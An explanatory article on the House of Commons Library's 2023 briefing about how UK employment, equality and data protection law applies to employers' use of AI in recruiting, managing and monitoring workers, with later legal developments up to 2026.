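# The House of Commons Library briefing on artificial intelligence and employment law

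## What is the briefing, and what did it tell MPs?

*Artificial intelligence and employment law* is a research briefing on how UK law applies when employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to recruit, manage and monitor people. The House of Commons Library published it for members of Parliament (MPs) on 11 August 2023, as number CBP-9817. It covers the tools employers were using, the existing law relevant to them, and the reforms that politicians, unions and others had proposed. Its main legal finding was that the UK had no statute written for AI at work, so older, more general law governed its use.

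### The Library and its briefings

The House of Commons Library is a research and information service inside the UK Parliament. Young (2020), in *How to use the Commons library*, dates the Library to 1828 and its research service to 1946. According to the Library's *Our values* page, its researchers, statisticians and librarians answer MPs' questions in confidence and also publish briefings that anyone can read. The law firm Wiggin (2023) says these briefings are worth reading for outsiders because they show what information MPs are likely to have when they consider changing the law.

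The House of Commons Library serves MPs of all parties, so a briefing that recommended a new law would take sides among them. The Library's *Editorial policy* says that authors covering a politically controversial subject often include a variety of views, none of which count as their own or the Library's. The AI briefing therefore reported other people's proposals. SMB's *Artificial intelligence and employment law*, written by a law firm, notes that the briefing put forward no legal changes of its own.

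Library briefings also carry a standard disclaimer that they are not legal advice and that the Library does not necessarily update them when the law changes. The date on a briefing marks its last significant amendment. *‘Good work’ and the Employment Rights Bill* (Parry and Brione, 2025), a later Library briefing, cited CBP-9817 on bias in recruitment algorithms and still dated it 11 August 2023. CBP-9817 is therefore best read as an account of the law in summer 2023.

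### Why the subject came up in 2023

The Library chooses its subjects partly by what is topical and what is going on in Parliament, and by mid-2023 AI at work met both criteria. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. In March the government had published a White Paper (a statement of policy) that left AI to existing regulators. On 26 April, Mick Whitley, the Labour MP for Birkenhead, opened a debate on AI and the labour market in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. A minister speaks last in debates there, and MPs cannot vote on the topic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market Debate* (2023).

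Whitley began with several paragraphs warning about lost jobs and eroded rights, then told the room that ChatGPT had written them. The transcript in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023) records two concerns, unemployment and the treatment of people who keep their jobs but are managed by software. On unemployment, Whitley said that automation could eliminate 7% of UK jobs within five years and as many as 30% within twenty. On management by software, Whitley drew on a survey of thousands of workers by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most UK trade unions. Damian Collins, a Conservative, asked what happens to drivers and couriers with families or second jobs if the app they use to find work favours people who are always available.

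On 17 May Whitley introduced a bill on AI and workers' rights. In Hansard's official record, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), he admitted that it was unlikely to become law but hoped that it would not "gather dust in the House of Commons Library". The Library's briefing followed in August and dealt mainly with the second of Whitley's worries, the one that employment law can do something about.

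### Three uses of AI at work

In its summary of the briefing, the Library defined algorithmic management as employers' use of AI or other algorithmic tools to manage workers. The youth employment charity Movement to Work reprinted parts of that summary. The words "or other" widen the definition considerably, since it then covers even a scheduling formula that uses no machine learning. The summary divides the tools into recruitment, the allocation and assessment of work (which most accounts of the briefing call line management), and monitoring.

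Employers can use software at every stage of recruitment. It can draft the advert, work out from a job description which skills to look for, and search for people who have them. A chatbot then guides candidates through the application. Screening software sorts applicants by the skills, education and experience it extracts from their CVs, and some recruiters add computer-scored tests. Global Workplace Insider's *Artificial intelligence and employment law* (2023) describes video interview systems that interpret a candidate's non-verbal communication for the employer.

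These tools appeal to employers because they reduce paperwork and may produce a better shortlist. The main worry is bias, which the Library traced to the way developers train them. Nash gives the best-known example in *AI in employment*. In 2014 Amazon developed a CV-screening algorithm using a decade of its own recruitment data. Most of the people it had hired were men, and the tool marked down applications from women. Amazon scrapped it. But according to SMB, the Library found it difficult to conclude that AI was any more or less biased than human decision-makers. The Amazon case supports that caution as much as the worry, because the tool's bias came from hiring decisions people had already made.

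Line management covers the day-to-day running of a workforce, and shift scheduling is the Library's plainest example. Kearsley explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Employment Law* that staff enter the shifts they prefer, the hours they can work and the leave they want. The system uses till records, past traffic and weather forecasts to predict how many customers will come, then works out how many staff the business needs. It suggests a rota to the employer, which lets the business adjust staffing to demand almost as it changes.

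Employers also use algorithms to score productivity and performance, and the scores can influence decisions on promotion, rotation or dismissal. According to Nash, the Library saw benefits for both employers and workers. Workers get an assessment immediately instead of waiting for an annual appraisal, and a score may correct for a manager's prejudices. Critics complained that such systems lack a human element and miss potential that does not show up in the data. An employer may also be unable to explain how an algorithm arrived at a low score, and SMB adds that developers are reluctant to reveal workings they regard as their intellectual property.

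Monitoring was the most controversial of the three. Some products capture keystrokes, webcam footage, microphone input and emails that the worker wrote but never sent. More advanced ones show live streams of staff in a shared digital workspace. Employers and vendors defend monitoring on grounds of productivity and safety. The safety case is strongest for delivery drivers, because a system in the van can track speed, seatbelt use and the driver's physical state, and raise an alert. The Library set these arguments against the risks to privacy and mental health, and Wiggin adds that monitoring could create a culture of distrust and micromanagement. The safety argument for a seatbelt sensor does little to justify recording unsent emails.

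In practice, the three areas overlap. Wrigleys' *House of Commons Library publishes paper on AI and employment law* (2023) gives the example of ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft, where one system allocates jobs, sets fares, manages performance and collects customer ratings.

### How many employers were using AI?

To show how widely businesses were using AI, the Library cited research for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The research found that 68% of large UK companies and 15% of all UK businesses were using some form of AI by January 2022. Another 10% of businesses planned to start. Whitley had given the Commons the first two figures in May.

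The adoption figures provide very little information about algorithmic management. They come from *AI activity in UK businesses* (Evans and Heimann, 2022), a report by the consultancy Capital Economics. It counts a business as an adopter if it uses any one of five kinds of technology, whatever the purpose: machine learning, language processing, computer vision, data management and analysis, or AI hardware. Wrigleys lists the main uses as spam filters, chatbots, facial recognition, voice assistants and personalised shopping, most of which have nothing to do with managing staff. A company that uses AI to filter spam could therefore count as an adopter in the same way as one that uses it to rank job applicants.

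A low adoption rate in a sector also does not show that few of its workers are managed by algorithms. Adoption was highest in IT and telecommunications (29.5%) and legal services (29.2%), and among the lowest in hospitality (11.9%) and retail (11.5%). Yet shops and restaurants are where it makes most sense to base rotas on forecast customer numbers.

The report came out in January 2022, but its adoption rates are estimates for 2020. Evans and Heimann modelled them from official statistics and a survey of 2,019 private businesses, 601 of them large, according to DCMS's *Artificial Intelligence Activity in UK Businesses, 2021*. The figures were about three years old when MPs received the briefing, and they predate ChatGPT.

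Newer figures are higher, though none is directly comparable. Parry and Brione cite an estimate from the Pissarides Review, a research project on the future of work, that 80% of UK firms had adopted AI, robotic or automated equipment over about two years. They also cite a survey in which 20% of the workforce used AI-related software, mostly people in higher-skilled and better-paid jobs. In data for 2023 to 2026, the ONS, the UK's official statistics office, found that the most common use of AI was improving business operations, which over 60% of larger businesses reported. It found no widespread change in overall headcount so far. "Business operations" may or may not include managing staff, so the number of UK workers under algorithmic management remains unclear.

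### No AI statute, and five bodies of general law

The Library found no UK law made specifically for AI in the workplace. This did not leave employers free to do as they liked. Employment rights in Britain come from legislation, from individual contracts and from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, and all of these apply whether a manager or a machine makes the choice. The Library surveyed five areas:

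- Common law: employer and employee owe each other a duty of mutual trust and confidence, which is harder to honour when the employer cannot explain a decision.
- Equality: the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as age, sex, race or disability.
- Unfair dismissal: the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees with enough service (two years in 2023), including where a flawed AI system led to the dismissal.
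- Privacy: Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, restricts surveillance of workers.
- Data protection: the UK GDPR (the general data protection law that the UK kept from the EU after Brexit) and the Data Protection Act 2018 limit how employers use personal data and automate decisions.

Summaries of the briefing disagree about the first item. Kearsley and Nash write that AI threatens "mutuality of obligation", while Global Workplace Insider names the duty of trust and confidence. Trust and confidence makes better sense, because the Library was concerned with whether employers could explain their decisions and show good faith. Mutuality of obligation concerns the separate question of who counts as an employee.

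That question decides which of the five areas a person can rely on. An employee works under a contract of employment. As SMB explains, such a contract needs mutual obligations, in which the employee promises to do the work personally and the employer promises to pay for it. Courts also look at how much control the employer has. "Worker" is a wider category that includes every employee. It also includes anyone else who agrees to do work personally for a business, unless they run their own business and the other party is its customer. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers in this sense. People who are genuinely in business for themselves are neither employees nor workers.

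Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but only employees can claim unfair dismissal. Discrimination law protects employees, workers and job applicants, and data protection law covers anyone whose personal data the business handles. App-based drivers and couriers are among those whom algorithms manage most closely, and many of them are not employees. If an app shuts down a driver's account, the driver may therefore have no unfair dismissal claim, however poor the reason. Collins argued in the April debate that app companies should treat such people as employees.

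In Great Britain, someone who does have a claim for unfair dismissal or workplace discrimination takes it to an employment tribunal. The tribunal hears evidence from both sides, decides whether the employer broke the law and can order compensation. Either side can appeal on a point of law to the Employment Appeal Tribunal.

Travers Smith's *Employment Update* (2023) describes a case in which a man with dyspraxia, which affected his written communication, applied for a job at the engineering firm AECOM. The firm required candidates to create an account and fill in a short online form. He asked to apply orally instead. The HR department replied by email that he must use the form but could have help if he identified the parts he found difficult, which he did not do. The tribunal held that AECOM should have telephoned him and had failed in its duty to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled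 applicant. He received £2,000 for injury to feelings and £700 in interest. The form involved no AI, but the same duty would apply if an employer used a chatbot or an automatically scored test.

The applicant in that case knew what the obstacle was. A tribunal acts only when somebody brings a claim, and workers who don't know their employer is using AI may not realise they have grounds for one. Whitley told the Commons in May 2023 that employers were often introducing AI without consulting or even informing their workers.

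## Can an employer be held liable when an algorithm discriminates or dismisses?

An employer can in principle be held liable, because it is still the one rejecting or dismissing the person, even if it relies on a software score. Proving the case is harder. As of December 2026, no UK tribunal appears to have given a final ruling on whether an algorithmic decision was discriminatory or unfair.

### How a tool becomes biased

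Developers typically train a screening tool on records of past applicants, including whom the firm interviewed, hired or later rated highly. They use a model to find the features that went along with success, and it then scores new applicants by how far they share those features. This procedure doesn't distinguish features that made someone good at the job from those that merely happened to accompany success. The law firm Lewis Silkin illustrates the problem with the 2023 Booker Prize, whose shortlist of six included three authors called Paul. A program that had to predict the shortlist would probably treat the name as a key factor, even though it wasn't why those authors were chosen. A preference for the name would also favour men.

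The records may reflect prejudiced past decisions, as at Amazon, or include too few people from some group for the model to score them accurately. Deleting sex or race from the data does not solve this, because other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports club, stand in for them. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights that using less data can even create more bias (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

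Tools that rate existing staff can also be unfair because of what they measure. A tool based on parcels per hour will mark down a driver who is slower because of a bad back, and one based on customer reviews will carry customers' prejudices into the rating.

A tool can be biased without being unlawful. A model that favours people called Paul is unfair to people called Peter, but they can claim discrimination only if the bias is linked to a protected characteristic.

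### What the Equality Act prohibits

Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer directly discriminates if it treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, even if it meant no harm. A tool that took sex as an input and deducted points from women would be a clear case, and one that deducted points for the words "women's football club" would come close. Apart from narrow exceptions, such as jobs that genuinely require a particular characteristic, an employer can justify direct discrimination only where the characteristic is age.

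Few suppliers would knowingly sell such a tool, so indirect discrimination, under section 19, is the likelier claim. It has four elements:

1. The employer applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to the claimant, and applies or would apply it to people without the claimant's characteristic too.
2. It puts people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
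4. The employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The first element is broad enough to include informal policies and unwritten decisions, according to Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. A cut-off score inside a supplier's software should therefore count, even if the employer's staff have never seen it.

The law has also widened since the briefing. Since January 2024, section 19A has let someone without the protected characteristic claim if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage as people who have it. If a tool marks down career breaks and so disadvantages women, a man who took several years off to raise children may now be able to claim too.

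Disabled people have two further protections. Section 15 forbids unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability, such as a slow work rate or frequent absences. The claimant does not need statistics about other disabled people. An employer can defend itself by justifying the treatment, or by showing that it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have known. Section 20 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, a duty AECOM breached over its online form. The employer cannot charge the disabled person for them.

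### A worked example

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to an employer whose screening tool passes 150 of the men (30%) and 100 of the women (20%). One of the 400 rejected women brings a claim for indirect discrimination.

She first identifies the criterion, which is that applicants of both sexes had to reach the tool's cut-off score to get an interview. She then has to show that this put women at a disadvantage. The tribunal compares outcomes within a "pool for comparison", a term from the *Employment code of practice* (2024), the equality regulator's guidance on the Act. Here the natural pool is all 1,000 applicants. Women passed at two-thirds the rate of men. If the tool gave both sexes the same chance, a gap this wide would arise by luck less than once in 2,000 times. If only 10 men and 10 women had applied, and 3 men and 2 women had passed, each sex's pass rate would be the same as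 it is here, but the figures would be almost no evidence that the tool disadvantaged women.

Section 19 sets no fixed ratio at which a difference becomes a "particular disadvantage". A UK tribunal could find one at a ratio of 85% in a large pool, or decline to find one at 67% in a tiny pool. US federal guidelines of 1978, by contrast, used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, which the women's rate here would not meet.

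The claimant does not have to explain why the tool favours men. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants were less likely to pass a test for promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason. This is probably the most useful ruling for claimants challenging opaque software. The claimant must still show that the tool put her personally at the disadvantage, and the employer may answer that she failed for an unrelated reason, such as lacking a licence that the job required.

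The employer must then justify the criterion. Finding people who will do the job well is a legitimate aim, and so is getting through 1,000 applications in reasonable time. Proportionality is harder to show, because the employer needs evidence that applicants with higher scores tend to do better work and that no less discriminatory method would have served the purpose. It will struggle to show either if it does not know what the tool measures, and a supplier's assurance that the product is fair does not supply that evidence. An employer that cannot explain its tool may therefore lose, even though the Equality Act does not ban opaque tools, because the employer has to prove justification.

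The employer also cannot lower the cut-off only for women, since that would treat men less favourably because of their sex. The underlying difficulty, as the barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025), is that designers can code for fairness to individuals or fairness between groups, but very rarely for both. The safer remedy is to change the criterion for everyone by removing whatever widens the gap without predicting performance.

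### When the burden of proof shifts

In direct discrimination cases, the claimant has to show why the employer acted as it did, but outsiders can seldom see an employer's reasons. Section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 makes this easier. If a tribunal could decide from the facts, without any other explanation, that the employer broke the law, it must find against the employer unless the employer proves that it did not.

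The official notes to the Equality Act 2010 give the example of a man of Chinese ethnic origin who applies for promotion but is not interviewed, while white colleagues with less experience and fewer qualifications are. Once he has given enough evidence that his ethnic origin was the reason, his employer must prove that it was not. If software had made the selection, a low ranking would not be a defence unless the employer could also show that ethnicity played no part in it. Poor records can also leave an employer unable to prove its case. Brightmine's *Shortlisting job candidates* describes a disability claim that succeeded because the employer had kept no clear record and its defence was inconsistent.

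But a claimant must still prove the initial facts even if the employer stays silent, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021). Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail, which did not call the people who had rejected him to give evidence. A tribunal may draw common-sense conclusions from a witness's absence, but it does not have to. An applicant rejected by software could be in Efobi's position if no one from the supplier gives evidence.

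### Discrimination that nobody sees

The woman in the worked example had a strong case because she knew the pass rates. A real applicant sees only her own rejection.

In *Technology Managing People*, the barristers Allen and Masters examined this problem for the TUC in 2021 using case studies. One concerns online job advertising that marginalises female candidates. A woman who never sees the advert may not know there was a vacancy, so she has no rejection to challenge and no reason to look for evidence. The employer may not know that she was left out if it let an advertising platform choose the audience.

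The other case study is about software that scores job applicants by analysing biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. A rejected applicant at least knows that she applied and failed, but not how the software scored her face or voice, or whether it gave lower scores to other people like her. Data protection law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions, but to use those rights they first have to suspect that a decision was automated.

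### Manjang v Uber Eats

The UK case that came closest to testing these rules concerned Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who began working for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly ask him for selfies at first, but the checks, which used Microsoft's facial recognition software, became more frequent. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between his photographs.

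Manjang claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (mistreating someone for complaining about discrimination). The indirect claim fitted section 19 well because every courier had to pass the check to get work, and Manjang argued that the software was less accurate for Black faces. Microsoft had previously admitted that the software worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. His union, ADCU, added in *Uber facial recognition discrimination* that Uber had singled him out for excessive checks.

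Uber could cite an aim for the check, which Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes as a safety feature that helped the company meet UK licensing requirements. The outcome of a full hearing would probably have depended on proportionality, particularly on whether anyone had properly reviewed the mismatches. Uber said its process included "robust human review". The HR Director's *Uber Eats driver receives payout discriminatory AI facial recognition checks* reports that Uber also denied that automated facial verification was why Manjang had temporarily lost access.

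Manjang filed his claims in October 2021, and Uber asked the tribunal to throw them out. The tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022. In a passage quoted by the ADCU, the judge noted that the reasons Uber gave for the deactivation in its defence were inconsistent with those it had given Manjang at the time. Uber put this down to human error. According to the ADCU, the tribunal also rejected Uber's request to remove its UK company from the claim, which would have left only a Dutch company to answer it. The tribunal had scheduled a 17-day final hearing for November 2024, but the two sides settled in March that year.

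*Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, published by the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, gives these dates. The EHRC helped to fund the claim. Manjang had got his access back by then, but Uber Eats never fully explained to him how. *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, by the EHRC solicitor Ali-Adib (2025), records that the company paid without admitting liability.

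The case set no precedent because it was settled, and a settlement decides no question of law. The 2022 ruling decided only that the claim was arguable enough to continue, and one employment tribunal's decision does not bind another. No tribunal has tested whether the software was racist, as BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) pointed out, though some accounts treat the payout as a finding that it was.

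In August 2026, *AI tribunal rulings regulatory action*, by the training company Avado, still described Manjang's claim as the only UK tribunal case testing how discrimination law applies to algorithmic decisions. Official statistics do not count AI-related claims separately, so other cases may have settled unnoticed.

### Trust and confidence

Every employment contract includes a duty of mutual trust and confidence, even if it is not written down. Under the House of Lords' decision in *Malik v BCCI* (1997), an employer must not, without reasonable and proper cause, behave in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage the relationship of trust and confidence with an employee. The Library linked this duty to employers' ability to explain their decisions.

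Employers have no general duty to give reasons for everything they do, so a manager who cannot explain a poor rating has not automatically broken the contract. The legal risk comes from how the employer responds to a complaint. Suppose an employee's rating drops and she loses her bonus. When she complains, her manager replies that the system produces the number and nobody can change it. She could argue that the employer had no proper cause for the cut and refused to look for one.

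*Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) would help her, because the UK Supreme Court held that an employer exercising a contractual discretion must consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and reach a rational result. An employer that doesn't know which factors the software weighed will find it hard to show that it met these requirements.

An employee who resigns over a serious breach of trust, and can prove it, can claim constructive dismissal, which means the law treats the resignation as a dismissal by the employer. But the duty of trust does not cover dismissal itself, which the courts leave to the Employment Rights Act 1996.

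### Unfair dismissal

Under section 98 of the 1996 Act, the employer must first show its reason for the dismissal, which must be capability, conduct, redundancy, a legal bar on continuing the work, or some other substantial reason. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient. A dismissal is fair if it falls within the "band of reasonable responses" open to a reasonable employer, even if the tribunal would have decided differently. The same standard applies to the employer's investigation before the dismissal.

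A low score is at most evidence of poor performance or misconduct. It is not itself a permitted reason for dismissal, and the employer must still show reasonable grounds for believing that either occurred.

The Employment Tribunal case *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd* (2026) shows what that requires, although it involved digital records and no algorithm. A rooflight company compared a service engineer's timesheets with vehicle trackers and CCTV, found about ten hours that he had apparently claimed but not worked, and dismissed him for dishonesty after 12 years. Lambert had explained that engineers regularly worked through their breaks and added the time to their hours, and that his line manager approved the timesheets. The company dismissed him without asking her.

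The judge accepted that the director honestly believed Lambert was cheating but held that she had no reasonable grounds for that belief. The procedure was also unfair because the company had not sent Lambert the evidence before the hearing and did not explain in its dismissal letter why it had concluded that he was guilty.

A manager who acts on an unexplained score could easily commit each of those failings. The manager cannot give the employee the important evidence if the supplier keeps it secret, or investigate an innocent explanation without knowing what lowered the score. Herrington Carmichael's *Beware of Using AI in Redundancy Processes* applies the same reasoning to redundancy, arguing that employers should be able to explain why they selected an employee and give that person a genuine chance to challenge the decision.

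However, an employer that had checked the tool's accuracy, shown the employee the underlying records and looked into any objections might well act within the band of reasonable responses, even if nobody could reconstruct the exact calculation.

The two-year qualifying period for unfair dismissal claims that the Library reported in 2023 still applies in December 2026. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts it to six months from 1 January 2027. Someone who started work in June 2026 will therefore be able to claim if unfairly dismissed in January, instead of having to wait until June 2028. The Act also removes the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal. Discrimination claims have no qualifying period.

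### Is the existing law enough?

Ministers have tended to answer questions about AI at work by pointing to existing law. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025), a peer asked how employers will answer for harassment by their own AI systems. Baroness Smith of Malvern replied that the Equality Act already prohibits harassment at work, and that employees would soon be able to claim for harassment by third parties too. The wording of the law strongly supports this view. An employer that rejects applicants below a supplier's cut-off score has applied the criterion itself, and buying it from someone else is no defence under section 19.

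Others argue that such claims rarely get far enough for the wording of the law to matter. Ali-Adib lists the reasons why court cases about AI are rare: the systems are opaque, supply chains are long and may cross borders, and claimants may need a data scientist as an expert witness. Large companies can afford to contest every point. Employment tribunals do not normally order the losing side to pay the winner's costs, so even a successful claimant may have to pay their own. Bates Wells, Manjang's solicitors, called the current protections inadequate.

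Divided responsibility makes this worse, because the employer that chose the tool and rejected the applicant may not know how it works, while the supplier does. The applicant usually has no direct claim against the supplier, unless the supplier acted as the employer's agent or knowingly helped the employer to discriminate. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it is often hard to see where in the supply chain a decision is taken, or even whether it is taken in the UK. Suppliers also cite trade secrecy. Hooper urged the Committee not to be "hoodwinked" by that argument, since courts already have ways to handle confidential evidence.

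The two cases above suggest that the second view is more accurate for discrimination than for dismissal. Lambert represented himself with his brother's help, had a one-day hearing and won about seven months after filing his claim. Manjang had a union, a regulator, solicitors and a barrister, and after two and a half years his case was still at a preliminary stage. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that Manjang could not have afforded the case without the regulator's support. She said the EHRC itself lacked capacity more than powers, as its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012.

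Public employers also have a separate duty to consider equality in advance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without making sure that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer's refusal to release the details did not excuse the police. Private employers have no equivalent duty under the Equality Act to check a tool before they use it.

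## What limits does data protection law put on automated decisions and monitoring?

Data protection law comes closer than the Equality Act to requiring private employers to check a tool before using it, because it applies as soon as an organisation handles personal data, whether or not anyone can prove discrimination. An employer must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people what it does with their data, and assess serious risks in advance.

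Until February 2026, the law also generally barred organisations from using software alone to make important decisions about people. It now allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

### Article 22, the rule in force in 2023

When the Library published its briefing, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Rejection for a job usually doesn't change a person's legal rights, but its effect is serious enough to count as similarly significant. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* also counts the effects of shortlisting and promotion decisions as similarly significant.

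Although Article 22 described a right, the ICO treated it as a general ban. The ICO's *Introduction* to a 2026 study of recruitment lists three exceptions:

- The decision was necessary for a contract.
- The law required or authorised the decision.
- The person had given explicit consent.

An employer relying on contract or consent still had to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions applied to special category data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin and trade union membership.

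Under the ICO's guidance, an employer could not escape the ban by having someone rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended, because that did not count as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers, some of them based in the UK. It held that human involvement in several of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers had been little more than symbolic. The court was applying the EU's version of Article 22, so its ruling does not bind UK courts.

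### Articles 22A to 22D, the rule since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive. A rejection in January 2026 therefore still falls under the old rule.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It keeps the old test for a significant decision. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, the use of software to analyse or predict someone's traits or behaviour. A manager who simply adopts a personality score will find it hard to present the result as their own decision.

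Article 22B still bans automated decisions that use special category data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person explicitly consents to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. For the second, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the data must serve a substantial public interest. Few private recruiters could meet the public interest condition. An employer may also come under the ban unintentionally, because a CV that mentions cancer treatment or a post in a union contains special category data, and a tool that scores the whole CV may use it.

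Article 22C sets out four safeguards for every solely automated significant decision. The employer must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The ICO considers the new safeguards similar in practice to the old ones. The employer itself provides the human intervention, so the person has no right to an outside reviewer.

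Article 22D lets ministers change the scope of these rules through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations can specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, or as a similarly significant effect. A minister could, for instance, declare that checking a sample of rejections counts as meaningful involvement, which would exempt employers who did so from the safeguards. Ministers can also add to the safeguards, but cannot use these powers to amend Article 22C.

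### A score threshold under the old law and the new

In the earlier example of the employer with 1,000 applicants, software scores each one and emails a rejection to the 750 below the cut-off. A recruiter reads the other 250 applications. All 750 rejections are solely automated, however carefully the recruiter reads the applications that passed.

Under the old Article 22, the employer needed an exception. No law required it to use the software, so the only exceptions left were consent and contract. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who wants the job is in a poor position to refuse. For the contract exception, the employer had to show that automated rejection was necessary for hiring someone, and saving money was not enough. Guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018 accepted that it was necessary for a business with tens of thousands of applications. A recruiter could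 read the 1,000 applications this employer received, so the employer was probably breaking the law even if it offered every safeguard.

The employer can now rely on "legitimate interests", a more flexible legal ground that DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) identifies as the main gain for recruiters. It must have a legitimate purpose, need to use the data for that purpose, and check that the applicants' interests do not outweigh its own. It must also tell applicants that software makes the decision and explain how to challenge it. If a rejected applicant asks for human intervention, someone with the power to reverse the result should review the application rather than just run the software again.

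But the employer doesn't have to review all 750 rejections, only those that applicants challenge. People who assume they were not good enough are unlikely to challenge the decision.

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* extends the rules to some of the applicants who pass. If the recruiter interviews the 20 highest scorers and rejects the other 230 without reading their applications, those rejections are solely automated too, even if the recruiter clicks the button. But the ICO exempts yes/no screening questions, such as whether the applicant may work in the UK, reasoning that software enforcing a fixed rule evaluates nothing and so makes no "decision". Article 22A contains no such exemption, so a court could disagree.

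### "Recruitment rewired"

*Recruitment rewired*, published by the ICO on 31 March 2026, examined how many employers had noticed that Article 22 applied to them. The ICO talked to employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It searched the web and the sites of more than ten software suppliers for employers that seemed to use automated recruitment tools, then read their privacy notices and careers pages. It chose 37 employers, covering a range of sectors, suppliers and stages of recruitment.

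Thirty-seven employers took part voluntarily. The ICO met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Some demonstrated their software, and the ICO also received privacy notices and risk assessments. Most employers thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, because their managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37, not necessarily the 16 it met, were probably making solely automated decisions.

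The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which software marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Of these two groups, only the greens get a human decision. Human involvement counts as meaningful only if it comes before the decision takes effect and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it, so helping to design the scoring system months earlier is not enough.

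Such a review takes a lot of time when there are many applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending five minutes on each would take one person about 22 working weeks. DLA Piper expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to accept that they are making automated decisions and adopt the safeguards instead.

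Many employers thought the rules did not apply, so they had not set up the specific safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection. Most privacy notices were too general for candidates to learn how the software used their data. A few employers regularly checked outcomes for bias, but many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair.

The ICO sent recommendations to the 16 employers, and all agreed to act on them. It also sent advice to the employers where it found no clear evidence of automated decisions. It did not name any employers or examine what happened to individual applicants. The ICO had chosen employers that seemed likely to use these tools, so the study does not show that 16 in 37 employers across the economy make automated decisions. It does show that an employer's own description of its process is not a reliable way to tell whether the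 rules apply.

### Arguments for and against the change

Supporters of the new rules say that automation makes decisions faster and more consistent. Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring and improved staff retention. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), adds that uncertainty about regulation discourages firms from adopting AI, and cites a survey in which 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier. Because that survey was about AI in general, it is weak evidence that Article 22 was holding employers back.

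The same assessment reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. The figure for large firms was 10%. It suggests the figures are low because many systems keep a human involved. "Recruitment rewired" gives reason to doubt this, since most employers in that study also believed a human was involved.

The TUC opposed very similar changes in the previous government's data bill, which lapsed at the 2024 election, and civil liberties groups such as Open Rights Group objected to the 2025 Act. Their main complaint is that the law now leaves it to individuals to challenge decisions they may not understand. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 test of two AI recruitment platforms, supports that concern. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so an applicant could fall below a fixed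 cut-off on one attempt and pass on the next. Candidates could learn little about how the algorithm had calculated their scores.

Critics also doubt that anyone will enforce the safeguards. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says the regulator took "regulatory action" on one of the 25,582 data protection complaints of all kinds made in 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports a threat of legal action over thousands of complaints the ICO had allegedly ignored.

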